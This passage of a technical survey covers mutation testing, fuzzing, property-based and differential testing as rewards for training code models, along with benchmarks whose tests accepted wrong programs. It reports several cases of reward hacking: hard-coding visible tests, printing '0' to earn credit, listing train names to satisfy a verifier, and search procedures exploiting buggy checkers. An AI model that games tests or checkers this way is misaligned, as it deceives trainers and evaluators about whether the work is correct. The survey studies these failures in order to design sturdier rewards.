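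The 73% of faults that were linked to mutants are also limited evidence that adding tests to reject more mutants will catch faults. They show only that a test which catches the fault tends to reject extra mutants. In the leap-year task, the year 2000 exposes the missing 400 rule and also rejects the mutant that uses 300. The year 2100 rejects the same mutant, because 2100 is divisible by 300 and is not a leap year, but the program without the 400 rule handles 2100 correctly. A tester who added 2100 to reject that mutant would still miss the fault.

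In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), Papadakis, Shin and colleagues controlled for suite size, unlike Just and colleagues. Papadakis's team used the 231 Java faults from the dispute over coverage and 68 faults in four C programs, including the Unix tools Grep and Make. For each fault, they drew 10,000 random suites from a large pool of tests. Fixing suite size lowered most correlations between mutation score and fault detection from 0.35–0.75 to roughly 0.05–0.20.

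The ceiling that Chen and colleagues described applies to those figures, but not to another comparison by Papadakis and colleagues. At each size, they took the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores and compared their chance of catching the fault with that of all suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the gain averaged 11% for the Java faults and 46% for the C faults. They found no significant gain for 93 of the Java faults (40%) and nine of the C faults (13%).

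Among suites of the same size, a higher mutation score therefore means better odds of catching a real fault, but how much better varies a lot from fault to fault. One reason is that few mutants matter for any given fault. Half of the faults had at least one mutant that behaved almost exactly like them, but such mutants made up less than 1% of the total. The score counts every mutant equally, so most of it reflects changes unrelated to any given fault. A small difference in score between two suites for the same task probably means little.

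Companies have used the method on their own code. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of ACH, a system at Meta that creates mutants, looks for equivalent ones and has a language model write tests to reject the others. Meta's engineers accepted over 70% of its tests, across thousands of Android classes. Many accepted tests substantially raised the mutation score without increasing line coverage. Acceptance shows that engineers thought the tests worth keeping, but not that the tests later caught bugs.

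### Mutants as a reward for writing tests

A mutation score is a number that a machine can compute for any suite, so it can also serve as a reward for a model that writes tests. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, started from CodeRM-8B, a model that other researchers had already trained to write tests. When CodeRM-8B wrote 20 tests for a function, the first five accounted for over 85% of the suite's final mutation score. MIST-RL therefore rewards each test only for mutants that the earlier tests missed. The model sees a function and its correct code, and writes a sequence of tests. Test number $t$ earns

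$$r_t = \begin{cases} \text{a fixed penalty} & \text{if it fails on the correct code} \\ -0.5\,e^{t/10} & \text{if it passes but rejects no new mutant} \\ 0.05\,Q_t + \beta \Delta_t & \text{if it passes and rejects new mutants} \end{cases}$$

$\Delta_t$ counts the newly rejected mutants, with more weight on those in complex code, and $Q_t$ is a small bonus for specific checks. The paper gives $\beta$ as 3 in its settings and 1 in its algorithm. The suite's reward is the sum of the $r_t$ divided by the square root of the number of tests, and GRPO turns it into an advantage.

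Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, argue that a single advantage for a whole suite doesn't distinguish the tests that contributed to its score from those that didn't. Their model writes each suite as one answer, and they sample suites in groups of eight. A suite's quality score is 0.2 times the share of its tests that pass on the correct code plus 0.8 times its mutation score. A suite also gets a bonus if no other suite in its group has higher quality with no more tests, or equal quality with fewer tests. They then adjust the advantage for each test. A test's credit is the share of all mutants that it was the first to reject. They subtract the average credit of the tests in the suite, halve the result and add it to the advantage of every token in that test.

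The table applies both rules to the five mutants and the four leap-year tests, in the order 2024, 2023, 1900, 2000. For MIST-RL, it sets $\beta$ to 1, weights the mutants equally and leaves out the small bonus.

| Test | Mutants it is first to reject | MIST-RL reward | Ockhamareto adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3 | +3.00 | +0.175 |
| 2023 | 0 | −0.61 | −0.125 |
| 1900 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.125 |
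| 2000 | 2 | +2.00 | +0.075 |

Under MIST-RL's rule, the four-test suite earns 3.72 / 2, or about 1.86. A suite that tests only 2024 and 2000 also rejects all five mutants, and it earns 5 / √2, or about 3.54. Ockhamareto's bonus favours the shorter suite too. But a function that always answers "yes" would pass the shorter suite, because the expected answer to both tests is "yes".

The cause is the small set of mutants. MIST-RL's operators also change numbers by one and replace them with 1. Changing 4 to 1 produces a mutant that, of these four tests, only 2023 rejects, and changing 100 to 101 produces one that only 1900 rejects. With those mutants in the set, all four tests earn credit. A reward that penalises extra tests therefore removes any test that earns no credit from the chosen mutants, so the choice of operators matters more than when a tester only wants a score. The operators can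 also add noise by producing equivalent mutants, which no test can reject. MIST-RL's filter for these checks, for example, that a changed number differs from the original. Its operators include flipping a number's sign, and changing 4 to −4 would pass the filter even though a year is divisible by −4 exactly when it is divisible by 4.

### What the trained models achieved

Both groups report large gains in mutation score. Zhu and Wang's group tested on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems. Huang and colleagues' main benchmark was ULT, a set of 2,126 functions from real Python libraries. The two halves of the table use different mutants and base models, so their scores are not comparable.

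| Benchmark | Model | Mutation score | Tests per suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 29.2% | 2.33 |
| HumanEval+ | CodeRM-8B | 45.5% | 7.61 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen3-14B | 58.7% | 5.12 |
| HumanEval+ | MIST-RL | 74.0% | 6.14 |
| ULT | Qwen3.5-4B, no further training | 14.5% | 2.53 |
| ULT | Qwen3.5-4B, rewarded for suite quality only | 18.9% | 3.43 |
| ULT | Qwen3.5-4B with MIST-RL's method | 31.3% | 4.67 |
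| ULT | Qwen3.5-4B with Ockhamareto | 49.9% | 2.60 |

MIST-RL wrote shorter suites than CodeRM-8B, but longer ones than Qwen3-14B, a larger model with no special training in writing tests. Its lead over Qwen3-14B was much smaller on MBPP+, another set of short problems (70.3% against 66.5%). Part of the gain came from rewarding only new rejections, since the HumanEval+ score fell to 65.1% without that rule. Without the penalty for redundant tests, the score stayed high but the average suite grew to 14.2 tests.

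In the second study, Huang and colleagues wrote their own version of MIST-RL for the comparison and scored only the first five tests of each suite. The limit barely affected Ockhamareto, which wrote about three tests on average, while the other models wrote 12 to 16. Ockhamareto had the highest mutation score on all five benchmarks. On ULT, its first test alone rejected 33.3% of the mutants, more than the first five tests from the MIST-RL version combined. Removing either the bonus for short suites or the per-test adjustment lowered the score to about 40%.

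Huang and colleagues also measured how many tests a function needs before more tests add little. In a sample of 100 functions, the median was three and the range was one to 14, and neither a function's length nor its complexity predicted the number. Three tests makes sense for engineers who have to read and maintain them, but at three tests even the best suites in the sample rejected only about half of the mutants on average. A trainer who uses the suite as a reward has more reason to add tests, because every surviving mutant is a wrong program that would earn full marks, and running a few more tests takes little effort.

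Both models' tests need filtering before they can be used as a reward. About a quarter of MIST-RL's tests on HumanEval+ and nearly a third of Ockhamareto's on ULT failed on the correct code, so they would penalise correct programs. A trainer with a reference solution can discard these tests, and both methods already need a reference solution to mutate.

Computing the reward also takes many runs, up to one for every pair of test and mutant. Huang and colleagues cut the time to score a rollout from about 110 seconds to about one by building the mutants in advance, but running tests still took around 60% of the training time. Bruches and colleagues tried to avoid the runs with a model that reads the code and predicts whether the suite would run with a new test, whether coverage would rise and whether the mutation score would rise. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false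 predictions, was 0.69 out of 1. A policy could also learn to exploit the model's errors, as with any learned reward model.

### How far a policy's errors resemble mutants

The wrong programs in the earlier group of eight leap-year attempts fit the competent-programmer assumption well. Three lacked the 400 rule, as the first mutant in the table does. The other three checked only whether the year divides by 4, which is how the correct program behaves if the 100 condition is deleted. Zhang's wrong programs on MBPP, which read as honest attempts, suggest that real policies often make mistakes of this kind.

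Reward hacking breaks the assumption that the author was trying to write a correct program and came close. A function that returns "yes" for 2024 and 2000 and "no" for every other year passes all four tests, although the suite rejects every mutant in the table. It is the kind of "pathological" program that Budd and colleagues excluded from the start. A high mutation score is therefore evidence that a suite catches honest mistakes, but it gives little protection against a policy that can see or guess the tests.

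Even for honest mistakes, the mutation score counts every mutant equally, while a policy makes some errors more often than others. The missing 400 rule is one mutant in five, but it accounted for three of the six wrong programs in the group. The mutant that uses 300 in place of 400 counts just as much, though a policy might never write it. Two suites with the same mutation score could therefore reward very different numbers of wrong programs, depending on which errors the policy tends to make and how training changes them.

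On CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, Huang and colleagues replaced the mutants with wrong programs that human contestants had submitted. Ockhamareto's suites rejected 44.6% of them, against 32.4% for the MIST-RL version and 11.6% for the untrained model. This is some evidence that training on mutants carries over to human errors. Part of the gain came from writing more valid tests, since the share of tests that passed on the correct code rose from 13.8% to 61.5%. Contestants' errors may also differ from those of a model in training.

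Neither group went on to train a code-writing policy on its suites. In the closest experiment, Zhu and Wang's group used generated tests to choose among ten programs for each HumanEval+ problem. Choosing with MIST-RL's tests gave a correct program for 48.8% of the problems, compared with 45.7% for CodeRM-8B's tests, a lead of five problems out of 164. With 20 programs to choose from, the lead shrank to two problems. The best possible choice among ten programs would have reached 70.1%. A gain of 28.5 percentage points in mutation score thus made only a small difference to how often the chosen program was correct.

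A direct test of the method for rewards would train one policy on ordinary suites and another on the same suites strengthened by mutation testing, then compare the two on tests that neither had been rewarded for. Some related work uses mutation or stronger tests to train code writers in other ways. Bruches and colleagues describe PRLCoder, which uses mutated code to train a model that scores a program line by line, then rewards the code writer with those scores. This approach did better than rewarding only the final result, especially on complex tasks. They also describe UTRL and CURE, which train a code writer and a test writer together. In UTRL, the test writer learns to catch the code writer's bugs while the code writer learns to pass the tests. The test writer therefore targets mistakes that a policy actually makes, as do other methods that build tests from models' faulty programs, and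 its targets can change as the policy does.

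## Fuzzing, property-based testing and differential testing, 1990 to 2026

A suite that rejects all five leap-year mutants still accepts a function that answers "yes" for 2024 and 2000 and "no" for every other year. Running the function on a few dozen other years would expose it, and a computer can choose those years automatically. Judging the outputs is harder, because generated inputs don't come with correct answers. Fuzzing, property-based testing and differential testing each judge outputs with a different test oracle, and the choice of oracle determines which wrong programs a reward would accept.

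### Fuzzing and crashes

*Fuzzing* is the use of automatically generated inputs to make a program fail. It got its name in 1990, when *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, by Miller, Fredriksen and So, described an accident that led to the method. One of the three had logged on to his workstation from home on a stormy night, and rain on the phone line added stray characters to what he typed. They were surprised that this noise crashed programs, and went on to test almost 90 utilities on each of six versions of Unix. On every version, they could crash between a quarter and a third of the utilities.

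The oracle only checks whether a program crashes or hangs, so nobody has to work out expected outputs. About fifteen years later Miller, Cooksey and Moore, in *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing*, still counted only crashes and hangs. Many newer fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and alter them further, which improves the choice of inputs but doesn't help the fuzzer detect wrong answers.

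None of the wrong leap-year programs crashes on any year, so a fuzzer would accept them all, even after trying every year from 1 to 9999. Not crashing can therefore only be a minimum requirement for reward. When programs in *Agnostics* earned credit just for not crashing, the model learned to print "0".

### Properties and shrinking

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented a tool that tests Haskell programs for more than crashes. The programmer writes *properties*, rules that a function should satisfy for every input, and the tool checks them on many random inputs. For a sorting function, one property is that the output never decreases from one item to the next, which the tool can check without knowing the sorted list in advance. Programmers can also see how the random inputs are distributed and write their own input generators. Hypothesis is a widely used tool of the same kind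 for Python.

Some properties compare a function's outputs on related inputs. For example, sin(π − x) must equal sin(x), whatever the value is. Testers call such a rule a *metamorphic relation*, and *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on testing trained policies, writes it as

$$r_i(x,y) \implies r_o(P(x),P(y))$$

where $P$ is the program, $r_i$ is a relation between two inputs and $r_o$ is a relation between their outputs. A program that breaks a valid relation is certainly wrong, but one that satisfies it may be wrong too.

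Leap years follow a pattern that repeats every 400 years, so the leap-year function must give the same answer for a year and the year 400 later. Any 400 consecutive years also contain exactly 97 leap years. The table shows both properties applied to five wrong programs.

| Wrong program | Same answer 400 years later | 97 leap years in any 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the 400 rule | satisfied | broken (96) |
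| Checks only division by 4 | satisfied | broken (100) |
| Always "no" | satisfied | broken (0) |
| "Yes" for 2024 and 2000 only | broken | broken (at most 2) |
| Correct rule, applied one year early | satisfied | satisfied |

Checking that any 400 consecutive years contain 97 leap years exposes four of the five programs on the first random input. But anyone who can write that property already knows the 400 rule and could have tested the year 2000. The remaining program satisfies both properties and gets nearly half of all years wrong.

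The repeating pattern catches only the hard-coded function, and random years rarely reveal the violation because the tool must draw 1600, 1624, 2000 or 2024 out of 9,999 years. Checking the pattern on the suite's own tests works much better. The function returns "yes" for 2024 and "no" for 2424, so it fails at once.

Property-based tools usually *shrink* a failing input, replacing it with simpler inputs as long as the test still fails. If a leap-year program fails on 7600, shrinking should lead to 400, the smallest year it gets wrong. This leaves a short, readable test that a trainer can add to the suite, though it doesn't change whether the program earns its reward.

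The main difficulty is finding properties that are both true and strong enough to be useful. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) notes that testers usually guess metamorphic relations, mine them from data or crowdsource them, so the relations may be wrong. Its field, mathematical optimisation, is unusual because theory supplies many provably valid relations.

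### Comparing two programs

*Differential testing* runs two programs that should do the same job on the same inputs. If their outputs differ, or only one of them crashes or loops forever, there may be a bug. William McKeeman described the method in 1998 after several years of using it on compilers, which suit it because several exist for the same language. Csmith, a generator of random C programs published in 2011, found hundreds of compiler bugs this way. It has to avoid generating programs whose behaviour the C standard leaves open, because two correct compilers may treat them differently.

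When the task is to write a program, differential testing usually compares the submission with the reference solution. EvalPlus runs a reference on generated inputs to get expected outputs for its extra benchmark tests, and some auditors similarly compare a model's patch with the gold patch. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, identifies two assumptions behind this method: the reference meets the requirement, and the test ignores incidental behaviour. A flawed reference, such as a leap-year function without the 400 rule, fails correct programs, and a comparison that treats "Yes" and "yes" as different answers may also fail them.

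Using several independently written programs instead of one reference helps less than one might expect. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification and ran a million random tests on each. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent.

### How many random years it takes

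Suppose a trainer has a correct reference for the leap-year task and compares each attempt with it on years drawn at random from 1 to 9999. The program without the 400 rule is wrong only for multiples of 400, of which there are 24 in that range. One random year therefore exposes it with probability 24/9999, or about 0.24%, and it survives $n$ tests with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{24}{9999}\right)^n.$$

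For 100 tests this is about 79%. To have a 95% chance of catching the mistake, the trainer needs about 1,250 draws. Other wrong programs are easier to catch:

| Wrong program | Years it gets wrong | Survives 10 tests | Survives 100 tests | Survives 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the 400 rule | 24 | 98% | 79% | 9% |
| Checks only division by 4 | 75 | 93% | 47% | 0.05% |
| "Yes" for 2024 and 2000 only | 2,422 | 6% | about 0 | about 0 |

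Random tests are good at catching hard-coded functions, which pass a suite with a perfect mutation score. They are bad at catching small unintentional mistakes that mutation testing finds easily, so the two methods work well together.

Choosing inputs well greatly reduces the number of tests needed. If the generator takes half of its years from multiples of 100, each draw has about a 12% chance of exposing the missing rule, and 23 draws give a 95% chance of catching it. A tester can learn to check century years from the problem statement or from the conditions in the reference solution. A tester who reads those conditions and picks one year for each case needs only the four tests already in use. This function could also be tested on all 9,999 years, but few real programs have so few possible inputs.

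### What a run of passes implies

Testers often summarise the results of random testing with the "rule of three". If a program fails on a fraction $\theta$ of inputs, it passes $n$ random tests with probability $(1-\theta)^n$. This probability drops to 5% when $\theta$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if all $n$ tests pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. For 100 tests, the bound is 3%.

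The rule is correct for a single program that someone chose before drawing the tests. Even then, a failure rate below 3% may not be good enough. The program without the 400 rule fails far less often than that, and it is still wrong.

In training, the tests also determine which programs earn a reward. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs for another task, and each fails on 5% of inputs. Each has a 0.6% chance of passing 100 random tests, so about six will pass. The rule of three would put each one's failure rate below 3%, which is wrong for all six. Only those six earn a reward, so training makes the policy write more programs like them. If the trainer keeps the same 100 tests, those programs pass every time, although each would fail a new set of 100 tests more than 99% of the time.

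Drawing new inputs for each group of rollouts removes much of this problem, because the inputs to hard-code are no longer known in advance. The program without the 400 rule would fail in about 21% of groups, so on average it would earn less than the correct one, whereas it would earn full marks every time on a fixed suite that contains no multiple of 400.

More random tests don't help if the generator never produces inputs that trigger the fault. The program without the 400 rule will pass every test if the generator only produces years from 1901 to 1999. After 10,000 passes, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.03%, but that bound holds only for those years, which don't include 2000. Generators written for a task can easily have similar gaps, for example by producing only short lists, positive numbers or valid text.

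### Properties in evaluation and feedback

Most work from 2023 to 2026 that applies these methods to language models uses them to find bugs or to help a model repair its code, without reinforcement learning. It is still relevant to rewards because it measures how often the checks are wrong.

Models used to be poor at writing properties. Vikram and Sunshine (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, found that GPT-4 could write correct tests for 21% of the properties extractable from library documentation. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, used a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent read a Python module, proposed properties that the documentation or code supported, tested them with Hypothesis, and checked each failure before reporting it. It wrote 984 bug reports on 100 Python packages and found real bugs, including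 one in NumPy, a numerical library, where a function that should return only non-negative random numbers sometimes returned negative ones.

Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 reports drawn from the top 80% by score and judged 56% of them valid. Of the 21 reports with the highest possible score, 18 were valid. The two reviewers often disagreed before discussing their verdicts, so even people struggle to decide whether a broken property is a bug. One report concerned a date library whose Easter function sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can also use the older Julian calendar.

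Rewards based on properties like that one would penalise correct programs. A trainer with a reference solution can filter out such properties, as with generated unit tests. Without a reference, a false alarm rate near 44% would seriously harm training.

*PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses properties to help models fix their own code. One model writes a program and another writes five properties and 64 inputs. The method discards any property that contradicts the problem's public examples and inserts the rest into the program as checks that raise an error when violated. The first model gets the violated property and the shortest input that triggered the error, and tries again up to five times.

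The argument for properties in this work is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. On 100 contest problems, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 63% and verified solutions correctly in 87% of cases. The gap was widest on the hard problems, where it solved 32.4% and verified solutions correctly in 76.5% of cases. Describing a failure as a broken property also helped the models more than showing the expected output. On a set of hard problems, 28.1% of programs were correct before repair, 32.0% after repair using a failing example, and 36.2% after repair using a property. Short failing inputs helped more than long ones, which is some evidence that shrinking is useful to models as well as to people.

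He and colleagues also found that, without the inserted checks, 64.4% of programs passed and 25.3% ran but gave a wrong answer. With the checks, the share of silent wrong answers fell to 12.6% and the share of passing programs stayed at 64.4%. The properties therefore caught about half of the wrong answers and seem to have rejected very few correct programs. This is a good result for a repair loop, but if the properties were the only source of reward, the other half of the wrong programs would get full marks.

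Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied fuzzing to the reward. Ray generated wrong answers, ran them through a deliberately buggy checker and a stricter one, and looked for answers that only the buggy checker accepted. This is differential testing of two checkers instead of two programs. The code tasks were simple functions, such as reversing a string or counting vowels. The wrong programs included some that hard-coded the visible tests and some that only printed the expected text. In one series of fixes, the code checker accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs at the start. It accepted 26 after it stopped counting printed text as an answer, and none after Ray added hidden tests.

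The final zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ray built the strict checker to block the same mistakes that the fuzzer produced. Those 100 cases also contained no correct programs, so they couldn't show whether the strict checker was too strict. In a separate check on 20 programs, it accepted all four correct ones. Ray trained no language model, but simple search procedures that received only the reward learned to exploit the buggy checkers for arithmetic and for structured tool calls. On the arithmetic tasks, they reached a reward of about 0.97 out of 1, while only 15–17% of their answers satisfied the strict checker. The method takes little computing power, so a trainer could run it on any reward before training.

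### Results from reinforcement learning

Few studies have trained a model on rewards of this kind. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing rewards for generated code on execution whenever an oracle is available. In most of this work the oracle is an ordinary set of tests, but three studies from 2026 tried something else, each on a different kind of task.

Kadam (2026), in *Option-GRPO*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to use 12 Python libraries that it knew little about. There were no human-written tests, so a program's main reward depended on how far it got:

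| What the program does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Cannot be parsed | 0.0 |
| Parses, but its imports fail | 0.1 |
| Stops with an error while running | 0.3 |
| Runs, but returns nothing | 0.5 |
| Returns a value of the expected type | 0.7 |
| Passes the property tests | 1.0 |

The steps up to 0.5 amount to the fuzzer's oracle. The property tests came from the libraries' *type annotations*, which are notes in the code on the types of value each function takes and returns. They checked, for example, that outputs had the right type, that the same input always gave the same output, and that any conditions asserted in the library's own code held. The always-"no" leap-year function returns text and never changes its answer, so it would probably pass tests like these and earn 1.0.

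On real tasks, 91.2% of the programs that passed the tests also produced the same output as a reference. The figure was 95.4% for single library calls but 76.6% for complete programs. Some of the outputs that differed may have been acceptable alternatives.

Training on such a reward could also have taught the model to satisfy the properties without doing the task. Kadam compared scores on the original tasks, judged by properties, with scores on 132 tasks from human-written tutorials, judged by reference output. The trained model scored 61.4% on the original tasks and 51.8% on the tutorial tasks, while the untrained model scored 28.5% and 21.4%. The trained model's drop was proportionally smaller, so there is little sign that it had learned to exploit the properties. But Kadam trained no model on ordinary tests, so the study can't show whether properties are a better or worse reward.

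Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, used differential testing without a reference solution. The model writes test inputs from the problem statement, without expected outputs, and then writes a group of programs. Each program's score is the share of inputs on which it gives the group's most common output.

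The majority answer is right for both 1900 and 2000 in the earlier group of eight leap-year attempts (two correct, three without the 400 rule, three that check only division by 4). Five of the eight return "no" for 1900 and five return "yes" for 2000, so only the two correct programs score 4 out of 4. But if five attempts lacked the 400 rule, one was correct and two checked only division by 4, the majority would be wrong about 2000. The five programs without the 400 rule would then score 4 out of 4 and the correct one would score 3, so GRPO would reinforce the mistake and penalise the correct program.

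On LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, Xu and colleagues found that programs that agreed with the majority on every input were still wrong 44.2% of the time for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 51.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Programs that agreed on half of the inputs or fewer were wrong more than 91% of the time. Disagreement is therefore better evidence that a program is wrong than agreement is that it is right. Their training method, ERPO, drops the advantages of the better-scoring half of each group and trains on the rest, which mostly pushes the model away from unusual programs. It also limits how random the model's choices can become. The table gives the share of problems that the smaller model solved.

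| Training of the 4-billion model | Solved in one try | Solved in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 34.4% |
| GRPO, rewarded by the problems' public tests | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| GRPO, rewarded by agreement | 27.8% | 30.9% |
| ERPO, using agreement | 36.7% | 46.3% |

The models were trained on the statements of the problems they were tested on, but never on the answers. Without further training, the ERPO model also improved on three other collections, where its average score in one try rose from 13.8% to 25.4%. Rewarding agreement directly barely helped, and it made the model worse when it had many tries, probably because its programs became more alike. ERPO reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In the group where five attempts lack the 400 rule, it would still push the model away from the one correct program.

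Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested a metamorphic relation as a reward. Their tasks describe a set of eastbound and westbound trains and ask for a logical rule that separates the two, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The ordinary checker runs the rule on the same trains, so a model can earn full marks by listing the answers ("train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound", and so on). The stricter checker renames every train and car, leaves the colours and other attributes unchanged, and runs the rule again, so a real rule still passes but a list of names fails.

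They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, one with each checker, for about 500 steps. With the ordinary checker, the model's reward and its score under renaming rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score under renaming levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points on a scale of 10 by the end. With the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero throughout. This is the clearest of the three experiments because the two runs differed only in the reward. However, it used one model and one benchmark of logic puzzles, so the size of the effect for ordinary code is uncertain.

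The renaming check never penalises a correct answer, because no correct rule can depend on a train's name. But it still accepts any wrong rule that fits the examples. For example, a rule based on colour passes if all the eastbound trains in the task have red cars, even if the intended rule was about their length.

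## Benchmarks whose tests passed wrong programs, 2021 to 2024

Before small test suites became a common source of reward, researchers used them in *benchmarks*, fixed sets of problems for comparing code-writing models. Three benchmarks from 2021 counted a program as correct if it passed the few tests that came with its problem. Between 2022 and 2024, other researchers checked the accepted programs by hand or with more tests and found that many were wrong.

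### Three benchmarks from 2021

Many researchers had scored generated code by how closely its text resembled a reference solution. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) argued that this misjudges programs that do the right thing in a different way, and found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. The paper proposed running unit tests instead, because human developers judge code that way. Its benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 Python problems, each with a function signature, a short description, a reference solution and tests (7.7 on average). The OpenAI researchers wrote the problems by hand because they had trained their model, Codex, on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which contains solutions to many published problems.

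They reported a score called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ programs for a problem passes its tests. If a model writes $n$ programs for a problem and $c$ of them pass, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over all problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one program each and 70.2% with 100. Large values of $k$ give a lot of weight to rare passes. If 2 of 200 programs pass, pass@1 is 1% but pass@100 is 75%, so two lucky wrong programs can earn most of the credit for a problem that the model never solved.

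*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems that Zhang later used. Google's crowdworkers wrote the problems, each with a brief description, a reference solution and three tests. The model sees all three tests in its prompt.

APPS is larger and harder. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 problems from contest and practice websites, with 131,777 tests. They called the tests a "gold-standard metric". The evaluation half averages 21.2 tests per problem, which leaves only about five per problem for the training half.

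### What the first checks found

Two of these groups looked for wrong programs among the accepted ones and found some, but they considered the problem small.

Austin and colleagues noticed an MBPP problem that asks for a function to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. No test string contained the character more than twice, and every accepted program deleted all occurrences. They wrote adversarial tests for 50 problems. The model had solved 33 of these under the original tests and 29 under both sets, so they estimated that about 12% of the solutions they counted would fail stricter tests. A problem counted as solved if any of the model's 80 programs for it passed, so the estimate leaves out wrong programs accepted alongside a correct one.

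They also found a program that hard-coded the answer to a test. The task was to recognise Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on), and 383 was the only Woodall number in the three tests. The program returned "true" for 383 and "false" for everything else. Nobody had trained the model to pass tests, and such programs were very rare.

Hendrycks and colleagues checked the APPS problems with the fewest tests. Their model passed 12 of the 890 problems with two tests, and 8 of those 12 programs were wrong. They calculated that the tests had accepted 8 of 886 wrong programs, or 0.9%, and concluded that the noise was small. But two thirds of the accepted programs were wrong, because the model wrote only 4 correct ones. For problems with three tests, only one of six accepted programs was wrong. The share of wrong programs among those accepted matters more for a reward, because training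 reinforces the accepted programs.

### AlphaCode's count of wrong programs

DeepMind built AlphaCode for programming contests, which require programs to be both correct and fast. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured how many accepted programs were wrong in existing collections of problems and in their own, CodeContests. For each collection, they picked 50 problems where a small version of their model had passed the tests, and read one accepted program for each.

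| Collection | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, before extra tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

APPS had more tests per problem than HumanEval, but the share of wrong programs among those that passed was twice as high. Li and colleagues point out that the average number of tests can be high even when some problems have very few, and that many tests may check similar cases. APPS problems are also harder, so fewer of the programs models write for them are correct to begin with.

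Their own collection had weak tests partly because Codeforces, the contest website that supplied many of its problems, does not display tests longer than about 400 characters. They generated more tests by randomly flipping bits in existing inputs, adding to or subtracting from integers, and swapping or replacing characters. They ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same answer, which became the expected output. This also removed many inputs that broke the problem's rules, since solutions are likely to disagree on them. They stopped at 200 new tests or 10 hours of computing per problem.

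Finally, they dropped evaluation problems with fewer than five hidden or generated tests, as well as problems whose tests all had the same expected output, which a program that always printed "YES" could pass.

The 4% rate comes from only two programs out of 50, and a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%. The fall from 62% to 4% is due both to the new tests and to the removal of badly tested problems. Li and colleagues removed such problems only from the evaluation sets, and the 13,328 training problems received fewer generated tests on average (79, against about 190). Anyone who uses the training problems for reward therefore can't assume a 4% rate. Other researchers later rebuilt the collection's tests.

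The new tests also did little to catch slow programs. After the change, 42% of accepted programs were correct but too slow, probably because small changes to a short input rarely produce one long enough to reveal a slow method.

### How EvalPlus generates tests

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, which automatically enlarges a benchmark's test suites. Applying it to HumanEval produced HumanEval+, which has 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as the original.

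For each problem, EvalPlus first shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and asks for interesting new ones. Three prompts produce about 30 seed inputs. Asking a model is slow and costs money, so a program generates the rest. It picks an input from the pool at random and makes a small change to each value based on its type. It raises or lowers a number by one. In a string, it removes, repeats or alters a piece. In a list, it removes, repeats or adds an item, or changes one according to the item's own type. The changed input joins the pool, so later changes build on earlier ones. This *type-aware mutation* runs for up to an hour, with a target of 1,000 new inputs.

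Some of these inputs make no sense for the task, such as a negative length. Liu and colleagues wrote *contracts*, conditions such as "n must be greater than 0", for 83 of the 164 problems, and EvalPlus discards inputs that violate them. Differential testing then compares the outputs of the model's program and the reference solution on the remaining inputs, allowing tiny differences between decimal numbers. A program also fails a test if it takes more than 0.2 seconds or four times as long as the reference, whichever is longer.

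The leap-year task shows why the seeds are important. A mutator that starts from 2024, 2023 and 1900 and moves one year at a time needs at least 23 steps to reach 2000. A model given the reference solution, which contains `year % 400`, would probably suggest 2000 straight away.

### What the added tests caught

EvalPlus found an error in a ChatGPT program meant to return the sorted, unique elements common to two lists. The program sorted the elements, then converted them to a Python set, which does not preserve order. It passed the original tests because its output for those lists happened to be in the right order. EvalPlus exposed the error by using [6, 8, 1] as both lists.

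Almost every score fell across the 26 models, with relative drops of up to 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. The effect on strong models is easiest to see when each wrote one program per problem, because each percentage then converts directly into a number of problems out of 164.

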